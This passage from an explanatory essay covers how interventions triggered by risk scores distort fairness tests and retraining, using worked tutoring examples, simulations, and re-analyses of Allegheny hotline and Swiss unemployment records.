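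Whole groups gain or lose according to how many H students they contain. Suppose the school consists of two groups of 1,000, and that 750 students in the disadvantaged group and 250 in the other have profile H. These are the shares of needy students with a tutor, or with a flag, in each group:

| | Disadvantaged group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Tutored before | 79% | 42% |
| Flagged, strength below 0.588 | 86% | 40% |
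| Flagged, strength above 0.588 | 14% | 60% |

The observational test would reject this predictor at strengths of both 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.75, the predictor flags 32% of failures in the disadvantaged group and 81% in the other. At 0.5, the rates are 78% and 28%, and the disadvantaged group is better off than before. The test detects a difference in both cases but doesn't show whether the predictor severely harms the disadvantaged group.

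This predictor behaves differently from the H/L predictor in the tutoring model, whose q always equals f. Within a profile, the H/L predictor cannot distinguish a student who failed from one whom a tutor rescued. To flag 80% of the students who failed and only 10% of those who were rescued, a predictor must have information that separates the two groups, such as a column for tutoring or grades from after the tutoring began. A very accurate predictor of the observed outcome might have that information. But the better it identifies students who had effective help, the less useful it is for deciding who needs help.

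Something like the flip has occurred with medical records. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) retell the case of a model that estimated the risk of death for patients hospitalised with pneumonia, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had often given them intensive care and it had worked. Sending them home because of that score would probably have made their outcomes worse than predicted. Van Geloven and colleagues see a similar weakness in QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during follow-up, so some people may appear low-risk because similar people later took the drug.

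van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved a simple condition for this kind of harm. They considered an old policy that treats everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats only people whose predicted outcome is above a cut-off. A group does worse under the new policy exactly when it loses a treatment that was helping or gains one that hurts. How accurate the model was on past data doesn't appear in the condition at all. The H students aren't quite covered, because only 90% of them had tutors, but what happens to them above the flip is the first kind of harm.

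### When passing one test guarantees passing the other

The formula with q covers only tutoring that never harms. The balance theorem of Coston and colleagues also covers harmful tutoring, and it holds even if the records omit some of the reasons why teachers chose particular students. Under mild conditions, chiefly that some students of each kind had no tutor, a predictor that passes the observational test also passes the counterfactual one if and only if the balance holds.

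Among the students in a group who failed, some had tutors and some did not, so the share flagged is the sum of a part from each. The observed outcome is the outcome with help for students who had tutors and the outcome without help for the rest. The observational test requires the two parts to add up to the same total in both groups, while the counterfactual test uses only the outcome without help. Both can hold together only if the difference between the groups in the tutored part exactly cancels the difference that their untutored part would have under counterfactual equalized odds. The same must be true for the students who passed.

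Coston and colleagues give a set of independence conditions that are sufficient for this:

- The groups have the same observed failure rate.
- They have the same need rate.
- Among students with the same flag and the same outcome without help, tutors are equally common in both groups.
- Taken together, the outcome with help, the flag and the tutoring are unrelated to group.

The last condition is the strictest. It implies, among other things, that the school tutors the same share of each group, that the predictor flags the same share of each group, and that the groups would fail equally often if everyone had a tutor.

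Real groups seldom meet all four conditions. Schools usually worry about fairness because one group is doing worse, which makes it likely that the groups' need rates or failure rates differ. Coston and colleagues cite research suggesting that in child welfare and criminal justice, people of some races are more likely to face an intervention than others at the same risk, which would break the third condition. Even with unbiased teachers, a school would break the last condition if one group would still fail more often with tutors. Two groups that met all four conditions would differ so little in the school's records that the school would have little reason to compare them.

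These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the formula with q shows some other ways to achieve balance. If tutoring never harms and both groups have the same q, the counterfactual true positive rates are equal when q equals t or when tutors rescued the same share of needy students in each group. The false positive rates must match too. Among students who would pass without a tutor, the share flagged is

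f − (q − f) × (rescued students / students who would pass without a tutor).

The need rate doesn't affect the counterfactual true positive rate, but it does affect the counterfactual false positive rate, because a group with more needy students has more rescued students for each student who would pass alone. In the tutoring model, equal baseline opportunity rates would be enough for both tests to agree only because q equals f. Suppose instead that q is 0.3, f is 0.1, and tutors rescued 30% of needy students in both groups. If the need rates are 0.4 and 0.2, the predictor flags 6% of the students who don't need a tutor in the first group and 8.5% in the second. Equal baseline opportunity rates aren't enough under the lottery either, because it makes q equal to t and therefore different from f.

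### An experiment in which the less-treated group loses

Coston and colleagues tested the consequences on synthetic data, where they could generate each case's outcome both with and without treatment. They created 100,000 cases and split them evenly into two groups. Without treatment, both groups had the same risk of a bad outcome, 40% on average. Treatment cut every case's risk by 90%, to an average of 4%. The groups differed only in their chance of treatment. Riskier cases were more likely to be treated in both groups, but cases in one group were more likely to be treated than equally risky cases in the other. As a result, 71% of cases in that group were treated, compared with 40% in the other.

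Coston and colleagues trained the starting predictor on untreated cases to estimate the outcome without treatment, and it satisfied counterfactual equalized odds. But it looked slightly unfair when measured against observed outcomes, so they applied a standard correction that adjusts each group's scores until the observed error rates match. The table gives the false negative rates before and after the correction. These rates average the scores instead of counting flagged cases, so a case with a bad outcome and a score of 0.7 counts as 0.3 of a miss.

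| | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, before correction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Observed rate, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual rate, before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual rate, after correction | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The correction removed a difference of 0.02 in the observed rates but created one of 0.06 in the counterfactual rates. It made the scores worse for both groups, especially the group that initially had less treatment. Coston and colleagues conclude that the correction, which was meant to promote fairness, compounded the original discrimination.

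This is the reverse of the tutoring model, where the group with more help loses. The result differs because q is on the other side of t. In the experiment, treatment went mostly to high-risk cases, and the scores tracked the outcome without treatment. The rescued cases therefore tended to have high scores, while many of the cases that ended badly were lower-risk and untreated. Before the correction, q was above t in both groups.

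The published rates give a rough estimate of q after the correction. Of the cases that would have gone badly without treatment, about 80% in the more-treated group and 50% in the less-treated group were treated. Treatment prevented about 95% of the bad outcomes, so it rescued roughly 76% and 48% of these cases. After the correction, t was 0.37 in both groups, and the formula gives a q of about 0.44 for the more-treated group and 0.35 for the less-treated group. (These figures are approximate because the published rates are rounded and treatment harms a few cases in the simulation.) The more-treated group has a q well above t and a large share of rescued cases, so its counterfactual true positive rate rises to 0.42. In the less-treated group, q is slightly below t, and the rate is 0.36. This doesn't exactly match the bottom row of the table of four cases, because q differs between the groups,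 but the more-treated group has the higher rate for the same reason.

The correction also made the less-treated group's scores almost useless for finding the cases in need, an effect that the false negative rates don't reveal. Before the correction, cases that would go badly without treatment had an average score of 0.50 in both groups, and the others had 0.33. Afterwards, the averages were 0.42 and 0.30 in the more-treated group, but 0.36 and 0.34 in the less-treated group. Effective treatment had made the more-treated group's observed outcomes harder to predict, and the correction achieved equality partly by making the less-treated group's scores equally uninformative about its own observed outcomes.

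Coston and colleagues repeated the experiment with other settings. When they halved the extra push towards one group, the counterfactual false negative rates after correction were 0.61 and 0.64. When they restored the push but had treatment cut risk by only 70%, the rates were 0.64 and 0.65, so the gap nearly vanished. A school that looked only at the gap would miss that both groups were still much worse off than before the correction, when their rates were about 0.50.

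A different fairness check on the same kind of data could instead hurt the more-treated group. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, adapted this design to study calibration, which requires predicted risks to match how often the outcome occurs. They point out that if a subgroup regularly gets effective treatment, a model can seem to overestimate its risk even when the model is right about what would happen without treatment. In the 2020 data, bad outcomes occurred in about 11% of the more-treated group and 22% of the less-treated group, although both groups had a 40% risk without treatment. Recalibrating the scores to those observed rates would cut the more-treated group's average score to half that of the other group. With a single cut-off, most of the flags would then go to the less-treated group.

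## Simulations of deployment and retraining

The predictors discussed so far were trained on records from before they were deployed. Once a school starts giving tutors to flagged students, its new records partly reflect the flags. Even if next year's class matches the last one exactly in grades, absences, need and response to tutoring, different students will pass because different students had tutors.

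Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, worked out which fairness measures this affects. A flag depends only on the student's file, so if the files stay the same, the predictor flags the same share of each group as before. If it met demographic parity in training, it still does. Error rates and predictive values also depend on who fails. (The predictive values are the share of flagged students who fail and the share of unflagged students who pass.) Among students who are alike in everything that affects both tutoring and results, the failure rate is

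(1 − π) × P(Y0 = 1) + π × P(Y1 = 1),

where π is the share who have a tutor. The predictor doesn't change either probability, but it does change π, and the recorded failure rate moves with it.

The tutoring model gives an idea of the size of the change. Suppose the intervention has a strength of 0.5, and the district tutors exactly the flagged students for a year and then repeats the test on an identical set of students.

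| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, before and after | 29.6% | 21.2% |
| True positive rate (t) in training | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate after a year of use | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| False positive rate (f) in training | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate after a year of use | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In the minority, 972 students now fail, and the predictor flagged 480 of them. It also flagged 228 rescued students, who now count as false alarms. The predictor fails the observational test after one year, although neither its flags nor any student's need has changed. If tutoring always worked, no flagged student would fail, and t would be zero in both groups no matter how many needy students the predictor missed.

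### A simulated loan market

Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate the problem with simulated loan applicants, where the outcome is whether the applicant becomes a homeowner. High earners make up 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Lenders approve 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners in both groups. Without a loan, 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds of becoming a homeowner by ten, which raises the chances to about 98% for high earners and 81% for low earners.

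The first predictor uses income alone, and its predictive values start out equal in both groups. Lenders then approve more applicants from the lower-income group who had a negative prediction, perhaps as affirmative action, and change nothing else. Mishler and Dalmasso increased these approvals in steps, by up to roughly 60 percentage points. With each step, more of these applicants became homeowners despite the prediction, and the gap between the groups' negative predictive values grew. The settings imply that at the largest increase, the negative predictive value falls from 0.55 to about 0.24 in the lower-income group and stays at 0.55 in the other.

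The second predictor is a random number with a cut-off. It satisfies equalized odds because it is unrelated to the applicants. This time lenders approve more of the lower-income applicants who had a positive prediction. Both error rates fall for that group, and the gap between the groups again grows with the number of changed decisions. If lenders approved all of these applicants, the group's false positive rate would be about 0.14, compared with 0.31 for the other group.

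A gap was bound to appear because the lenders changed their behaviour towards only one group. But a gap also appears in the tutoring model, where staff apply the same rule to everyone. If staff ignore a predictor, it keeps the error rates it had in training. The usual fairness test relies on those rates, so it becomes less informative about fairness in use as the predictor changes more decisions.

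Counterfactual equalized odds doesn't have this weakness, because reassigning tutors changes neither the flags nor Y0. Mishler and Dalmasso argue that a predictor of the outcome without help would therefore not need retraining to account for its own effects. This assumes that the population stays the same and that tutoring one student doesn't affect another's result.

### Retraining on the two profiles

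A district whose predictor used to catch 80% of failures and now catches half would probably assume it was out of date and retrain it. Retraining can go badly wrong in the school where, without a tutor, 80% of students with profile H and 40% of those with profile L would fail. Suppose the school tutors everyone in the flagged profile and nobody else, and retrains the predictor every summer on that year's results.

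When H students have the tutors, they fail at a rate of 0.8 × (1 − s), and L students fail at a rate of 0.4. H therefore stays flagged as long as s is below 0.5. When s is above 0.5, tutored H students fail less often than untutored L students, so the retrained predictor flags L. The next year, H students fail at a rate of 0.8 and L students at 0.4 × (1 − s), so retraining moves the flag back to H, and the flag keeps switching between the groups with each retraining.

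The table shows two rounds of retraining at a strength of 0.8. The first predictor learns from the years when teachers tutored 90% of H students and 10% of L students.

| Year | Profile tutored | H students who fail | L students who fail | All failures | Needy students tutored | Profile flagged next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor | Mostly H | 22% | 37% | 592 | 63% | L |
| 1 | L | 80% | 8% | 880 | 33% | H |
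| 2, after one retraining | H | 16% | 40% | 560 | 67% | L |
| 3, after two retrainings | L | 80% | 8% | 880 | 33% | H |

The school averages 720 failures a year, compared with 592 when teachers chose who got tutors. In the disadvantaged group, which has most of the H students, the share of needy students who have a tutor swings between 14% and 86%.

The tipping point is lower than the 0.588 at which the first predictor goes wrong, because the school now tutors all H students instead of 90% of them. At a strength of 0.55, the first predictor correctly flags H, and the error appears only after the first retraining. A one-year trial would therefore miss it.

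Training on all past years makes the reversals less frequent but does not end them. At a strength of 0.8, the school would eventually flag H in about three years out of four and average 640 failures.

The reversals are useful in one way, because each profile goes a year without tutors. Without them, 80% of H students fail in year 1 and 40% of L students fail in year 2. If the school recorded who had tutors and compared only the untutored students, it would see which profile needed tutors more.

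### What a stable point means for students in need

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Some such predictions make themselves come true. A risk score that brings effective help does the opposite. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of job centres that offer scarce training places to people at high risk of long unemployment, who then find work sooner if the training is any good. Tutoring is close to what *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls outcome performativity, in which the outcome changes and the person's recorded features do not. (This is only approximately true of schools, since a tutored student's better grade goes into next year's file.)

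A predictor is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the outcomes it has influenced produces the same predictor. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable predictor. Roughly, a small change in the predictor must cause only a small change in the data. The two-profile school violates this condition, because a tiny difference between two failure rates can move a thousand tutors.

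Help that follows the score gradually can behave better. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derived the exact path of retraining when the average outcome depends linearly on the current score. In the simplest version,

next score = a + b × current score,

where a is the part of the risk that doesn't depend on the predictor and b is the strength of the feedback. The scores settle at a / (1 − b) if b is between −1 and 1. To apply this to tutoring, suppose a student's chance of getting a tutor equals the student's risk score. The failure rate is then need rate × (1 − s × score), so a is the need rate and b is −s × need rate.

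At a strength of 0.8, b is −0.64 for H students. If their score starts at the true need rate, it goes from 0.80 to 0.29, 0.62 and 0.41, and settles at 0.49. The score for L students settles at 0.30. H still ranks above L, but both scores are too low, and the error is larger for H, the profile with more need. Hardt also shows that a and b can be recovered from three successive sets of scores. For example, H's need rate of 0.8 can be calculated from 0.80, 0.29 and 0.62, provided nothing else changed between scores and they contain no sampling error.

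A school with exactly 1,000 tutors also has a stable point if it is willing to divide them between the profiles. At a strength of 0.8, it would tutor 75% of H students and 25% of L students, and 32% of each profile would fail. The records would then show the same risk for both profiles, so retraining would give the school no reason to move any tutors, even though H students are twice as likely to need one. Tutors would reach 58% of needy students, compared with 63% when teachers chose the students and 67% if all the tutors went to H. One could defend the division for equalizing the failure rates, but it results in 80 more failures than tutoring only H.

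Stability therefore means that the scores correctly predict what happens when staff act on them, even if help doesn't reach the students who need it. Liley and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, reached a similar conclusion for risk scores in general. They showed that repeated naive retraining may settle on scores that predict their own effect or may keep alternating between two values, and they argued that neither is desirable.

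Health services already face this problem. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that a heart risk score refitted to current patients would estimate their risk after doctors had seen the old score and possibly acted on it. The developers of Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts emergency hospital admissions, raised the same concern in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. General practitioners could already see version 3 of the score when the developers were preparing version 4.

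### Retraining simulations with hospital records

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated these effects using real records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In their main retraining experiment, a model predicted which intensive care patients would die. They divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one period, simulated its use in the next, and then retrained it. To represent successful treatment, they changed a share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals.

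They set this share, the *effective intervention rate*, to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.75. This rate combines the strength of the intervention with how often staff act on the prediction. A rate of 0.1 could represent a treatment that saves 10% of these patients when doctors always act on the prediction, or one that saves 20% of those treated when doctors act half the time.

Vaid and colleagues kept adjusting the cut-off so that the model flagged 90% of the patients who died, so a worse model produced more false alarms. At a rate of 0.05, one retraining cut specificity, the share of survivors whom the model doesn't flag, from 0.44 to 0.27. The AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Mean specificity across all the retrainings was 0.60 with no effective treatment, 0.48 at a rate of 0.05 and 0.41 at a rate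 of 0.5. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect if rescued patients count as evidence of low risk.

Surprisingly, the smallest dose of treatment caused more than half of the damage, possibly because the simulation also includes neglect. Vaid and colleagues changed 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk to deaths, because doctors might pay them less attention. If a tenth of patients die, this adds about as many deaths as treatment prevents at a rate of 0.05. Some of the damage may therefore come from neglect, which doesn't depend on how well treatment works.

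In another experiment, the researchers simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict deaths. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths, so using the first model distorted the second model's training data. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which summarises the published version of the study, reports that specificity fell by 8% to 15% in this case and by 9% to 39% after one retraining of the original mortality model. A school could have the same problem if an attendance programme reduced algebra failures and the school then trained a model to predict them.

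Leaving treated patients out of the training data, or adding a column that marked them, didn't fully restore accuracy. Vaid and colleagues report their main results for all patients together, so those results don't show whether some groups lose more accuracy than others. Coston and colleagues compared groups in a 2020 synthetic experiment, but it involved a single fairness correction and no retraining.

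A model can also appear to get much worse without changing. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, took a published hospital model and varied how often an alert led to extra treatment and how often that treatment prevented the bad outcome. As both approached 100%, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. A value below 0.5 means that patients with high scores had fewer bad outcomes than patients with low scores, here because the treatment worked. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that models paired with the most successful treatments may look the least accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that when a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment, this can be a sign of benefit. A school that retrained its predictor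 because of such a decline could be replacing one that worked.

Two other simulations are sometimes grouped with these but study the opposite effect, in which a false alarm causes the outcome it predicted. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considered patients who would have survived but who a model wrongly predicted would die. Doctors who trust the model give them palliative care, they die, and the next model is trained on those deaths. In a simulation with about 31,000 intensive care records, the false positive rate kept climbing from its initial 0.2, while a measure equivalent to the AUROC stayed stable. The rate climbed more slowly when doctors trusted the model less. The follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), found less deterioration when false alarms were less likely to come true.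 It sets aside cases where a correct warning prevents the outcome, as a different phenomenon that needs different remedies.

Retraining can also improve a model's predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency department records from 2018 to 2023 with a model first trained on data from 2016 and 2017. Retraining it every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893. The model's predictions did not influence those records, so the new data reflected only changes in patients and hospitals.

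The size of the harm in these simulations depends on treatment effects that the researchers chose. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, a study of hospital readmissions, assumed that care prevents 10% of the readmissions it targets, and also tried 5% and 20%. It cites a review of real prevention programmes that found an average reduction of 18%. Compared with that average, the lower rates in the study by Vaid and colleagues are plausible for hospitals, but 0.75 is extreme, as is the strength of 0.8 in the retraining table above. Tutoring may be more or less effective than hospital care.

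A simulation can prove that retraining can harm people in need and show the direction of the effect under stated assumptions. It can't establish how often this harm occurs or how large it usually is, because those depend on how staff respond and how well help works, which are both assumptions in a simulation. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes measuring the effects in real care by comparing patients whose scores fall just above and just below the cut-off for treatment. Updating complicates this comparison because earlier patients' outcomes change the model or the cut-off, which affects who gets treated later.

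## Re-analyses of child welfare and unemployment records

Administrative records, unlike simulations, contain the effects of real help. Two teams have used such records to estimate what would have happened without that help, one for calls to a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania and the other for unemployed people in Switzerland.

### Two models for one hotline

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to an American child protection agency, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation ("screen in" the call) or not ("screen out"). Coston and colleagues used data on more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data included over 1,000 features for each call, including the type of allegation, the worker's ratings of risk and danger, and the criminal justice, child welfare and behavioural health histories of the people involved.

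Here the intervention is an investigation rather than a tutor, and it is less obviously a benefit because it can end with the child's removal from the family. The bad outcome is a re-referral, meaning another call about the child within six months, and Y0 is whether that would happen if the county did not investigate. Earlier work on the hotline had predicted placement outside the home. Placement is a more serious outcome, but the county observes it only in cases it investigates, so placement data can't show the risk without an investigation.

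Coston and colleagues trained two models with the same method. The standard model learned from all the calls and their outcomes, as a school's predictor usually does. The no-investigation model learned only from calls that workers had screened out.

The no-investigation model uses screened-out calls as substitutes for investigated calls with the same features. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the worker's decision and the risk of re-referral. Coston and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the records contain most of the information call workers use, but they acknowledge that nobody can test it. Every kind of call must also have some chance of being screened out, and investigating one family must not change the outcome for another.

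### Estimating what would have happened without an investigation

Comparing the two models requires an estimate of Y0 for every call, including the half or so that the county investigated. Coston and colleagues used *doubly robust* estimation, which has two ingredients: a predicted risk without an investigation, and an estimate of how likely workers were to screen out a call like this one. For an investigated call, the estimate is simply the predicted risk. For a screened-out call, it is

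predicted risk + (actual outcome − predicted risk) / chance of being screened out.

If the predicted risk is 0.3 and workers screen out one in four calls of this kind, a screened-out call counts as 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.25 = 3.1 when a re-referral followed and as 0.3 − 0.3 / 0.25 = −0.9 when none did. These values are meaningful only when averaged over many calls, not for an individual child. Dividing by 0.25 makes each screened-out call represent itself and three similar calls that the county investigated. If the predicted risk is too low, these corrections raise the average to the right level. The method is called doubly robust because the average is right if either the predicted risk or the screen-out rate is right. The counterfactual true positive rate is the sum of the values for flagged calls divided by the sum for all calls.

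The table shows how the choice of test changed the verdict on the two models.

| Test | Outcome used | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | What happened after every call | Standard |
| Screened-out calls only | What happened after those calls | About equal |
| Doubly robust test | Estimated outcome without an investigation, for every call | No-investigation |

The standard model is worse than the no-investigation model but does better on the usual test, because that test counts a high score as a false alarm if an investigation then protected the child. On the usual test, the no-investigation model seems to overestimate risk, while the standard model looks well calibrated. On the doubly robust test, the no-investigation model is well calibrated and the standard model's scores are too low. Testing only on screened-out calls avoids the mistake of counting those high scores as errors,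 but it doesn't show the standard model's main weakness, its poor performance on the cases that the county investigated.

Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, derived a condition for this kind of mistake. They considered a randomised trial in which an evaluator calculates a model's AUROC separately for treated and untreated people and averages the two. Their formula implies that, when treatment prevents bad outcomes, the average is biased in favour of models that give low scores to the people whom treatment helps most. An evaluator who relies on the average can pick the worse of two models only if that model has a stronger tendency to give these people low scores. The standard model in Allegheny seems to have had a strong tendency to do so.

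### Checking the scores against social workers' decisions

The doubly robust test has a weakness because it takes one of its inputs from the no-investigation model, so Coston and colleagues also compared the scores with what social workers later decided. After investigating, social workers may offer the family services, and they sometimes place the child outside the home. If they judge risk competently, the placed children should have the highest scores, followed by those offered services, the rest of the investigated cases, and then the screened-out cases. The no-investigation model's scores followed this order. The standard model rated more of the screened-out cases as high risk than of any other group, including the placed children.

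Neither model was trained to predict placement, but a good measure of risk should be related to it. The standard model had an AUROC of 0.48 for placement, slightly worse than chance. The no-investigation model had an AUROC of 0.62, which is better but still weak. Both 95% confidence intervals extended only about 0.01 on either side.

The county screens in about half of its calls. If it used the standard model to choose that half, it would screen out nearly 50% of the cases that ended in placement, about as many as if it chose at random. With the no-investigation model, it would screen in 73% of those cases. The difference between the models was larger for families that social workers had accepted for services.

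These comparisons treat the social workers' decisions as correct. If workers placed too many children from certain kinds of family, a model whose predictions matched their decisions would score better than it should. But both models used the same features, so the higher-scoring one had no extra information about what the workers thought.

The results also help estimate how often a real predictor flags rescued people, which the tutoring model left open. Nobody can identify the rescued children in Allegheny, but the placed children are a rough stand-in, since the county intervened most strongly in their cases. The standard model flags them about as often as it flags calls in general. If it predicts observed re-referrals better than chance, it flags those cases more often than that, so q is below t. This is the harmful direction, though q is not as low as in the tutoring model.

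### What the Allegheny data show about race

Coston and colleagues also checked calibration separately for Black and white children. The doubly robust test showed that the no-investigation model was well calibrated for both groups and that the standard model underestimated risk for both. But the usual test made the no-investigation model look unfair. Black children's cases were more likely to get an intervention that reduced their risk, so their recorded outcomes were further below the model's predictions. A county that relied on the usual test might have rejected the better model as biased.

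The Allegheny results are good evidence that the usual fairness test can mislead, but much weaker evidence that the standard model would harm one group more than the other. Coston and colleagues tested fairness corrections only on synthetic data, because re-referral rates and error rates in the Allegheny data were already balanced by race. The records therefore show that the model underestimated need in both groups, but not how a fairness constraint would have divided the harm between groups that differed more.

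### How strong the investigations were

The 2020 paper doesn't report the strength of the intervention, but later figures allow an estimate. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) gives average re-referral rates for the Allegheny data: 25% as observed, an estimated 30% if the county had investigated nobody, and 20% if it had investigated everyone. If an investigation never causes a re-referral, the strength is (30 − 20) / 30, or one third. If some investigations cause one, perhaps because more professionals are watching the family, the strength must be higher to produce the same averages.

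Under the same assumption, investigations rescued (30 − 25) / 30, or about 17%, of the children who would otherwise have had a re-referral. In the tutoring model, the minority ended up with less help than before only when tutors had rescued more than 29% of its needy students. The Allegheny interventions were fairly mild by comparison, so the standard model's poor performance is surprising.

A likely explanation is that the effect was much stronger for some cases than for others. If the strength were one third for every case, even investigating all cases of one kind and none of another could reverse their order in the records only if the first kind was less than 1.5 times as risky as the second. But an investigation that leads to services or removal probably prevents far more re-referrals than one that ends after a single visit. The same could be true of a school where the average student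 gains little from tutoring but the students in most trouble gain a lot. A modest average effect therefore doesn't show that a predictor trained on past results is safe.

Analysts who hand such work to AI may well get the standard model. Zhang and Coston created synthetic hotline records based on the Allegheny data and asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code to predict re-referral. They stated in the data description that investigated families were referred for services. None of the six older models wrote code that accounted for this. The five newer ones, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 23% of their answers and pointed out the problem without fixing it in another 57%. When the request included a few plain sentences about how screening might change outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the newer models got it right almost every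 time.

### Unemployment programmes and the gender gap in Switzerland

*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) examines how a fairness constraint on risk scores would change people's outcomes. It uses Swiss records of people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in 2003. Zezulka and Genin kept 64,296 people from the German-speaking cantons, half for training and half for the simulations. The outcome was long-term unemployment, defined as a further 12 months without work after a programme started, or after an equivalent date for people who had no programme. It affected 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

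The employment service offered six programmes. Zezulka and Genin used a doubly robust method to estimate the effect of each one on each person, under the same untestable assumption as in Allegheny. They had unusually good data to support it, including details of each caseworker and the caseworker's rating of the client's prospects. On average, vocational training, computer courses and language courses lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by 5 to 11 percentage points, and personality training lowered it by about 2. Job search and employment programmes raised it by about 2 to 3 points. Only 5% of the people in the simulation data were in the three most effective programmes. Another 18% were in job search programmes, and 74% had no programme at all.

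Zezulka and Genin then simulated what would happen if the service used risk scores to decide who came first in the queue for programmes. They compared two ways of ordering the queue:

- Highest risk first, modelled on the employment service in Flanders, which uses scores to decide whom to contact first.
- Middle risk first, modelled on an Austrian plan to concentrate support on people with neither very good nor very bad prospects.

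Of the programmes with places left, each person in the queue got either the most effective one for them or a random one. These two methods give a range for how well caseworkers might match people to programmes. The simulations also increased the number of places up to fivefold.

The risk scores came in three versions. The unconstrained version flagged more women than men, and its true positive rate was about 17 percentage points higher for women. One constrained version brought the shares of women and men flagged closer together. The other reduced the difference in true positive rates to about 4 points. Equal true positive rates are one of the two conditions of observational equalized odds. The table shows the gender gap in long-term unemployment, in percentage points, with the highest-risk people first.

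| Places | Choice of programme | Gap, unconstrained scores | Gap, similar true positive rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | Random | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| As in 2003 | Most effective | 3.2 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Random | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Most effective | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The constraint widened the gap in every case, and widened it more when the help was more effective or more plentiful. Women in the data had a higher risk than men, so unconstrained scores gave more of them priority. The constraint lowered women's scores relative to men's, so women and men received roughly equal numbers of places in the good programmes. With five times as many places and the best choice of programme, the constraint raised long-term unemployment among women from 35.1% to 36.2% and lowered it among men from 34.2% to 33.2%.

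The tables don't support Zezulka and Genin's further claim that fairness constraints undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall. The overall rate never differs by more than 0.1 percentage points between constrained and unconstrained scores. The constraint does change who benefits. Even with it, women were better off than in 2003, so in this study they lost part of a possible gain rather than help they already had.

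Queue order mattered less than the constraint. When each person got the most effective programme, putting middle-risk people first gave the same overall rate as putting the highest-risk people first, and a slightly larger gender gap (3.4 points instead of 3.2 at the original capacity). This weakens the Austrian argument that helping the people with the worst prospects is inefficient.

The harm to women here has a different cause from the harm in the tutoring model. The constraint itself hid women's need, by forcing the scores of a higher-risk group towards those of a lower-risk group. Past help can't have hidden much of that need, because it changed few people's outcomes. Based on the published averages, the helpful programmes prevented roughly 150 cases of long-term unemployment among the 32,148 people in the simulation data, around 1% of all cases, and the job search programmes probably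 caused at least 100. The observed outcomes are therefore nearly the same as the outcomes without help. In a school, past tutoring and a constraint like this one could both hide need at the same time.

The simulations varied effectiveness only by changing how well people were matched to programmes. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives a small invented example where the effect can be changed directly. In the example, care obligations raise the risk of long-term unemployment, and 60% of women have them compared with 20% of everyone else. A programme with places for 40% of people lowers each participant's risk by 20 percentage points. Assigning places at random results in a gender gap of 12 points. Putting the highest-risk people first reduces the gap to 4 points, and putting middle-risk people first increases it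 to 17.

If the programme lowered risk by only 10 points, the same formulas would give a gap of 8 points under the good policy and about 15 under the bad one. If it lowered risk by 30 points, the gaps would be zero and 20. A stronger programme therefore narrows the gap under the good policy and widens it under the bad one. The service had assigned earlier places at random, so the ranking of people can't flip here as it did in the two-profile school.

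*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) reuses the Swiss data to study rules that assign people to programmes directly, focusing on whether the assignments themselves are fair. It describes research on this question as limited.

### How much depends on the untestable assumption

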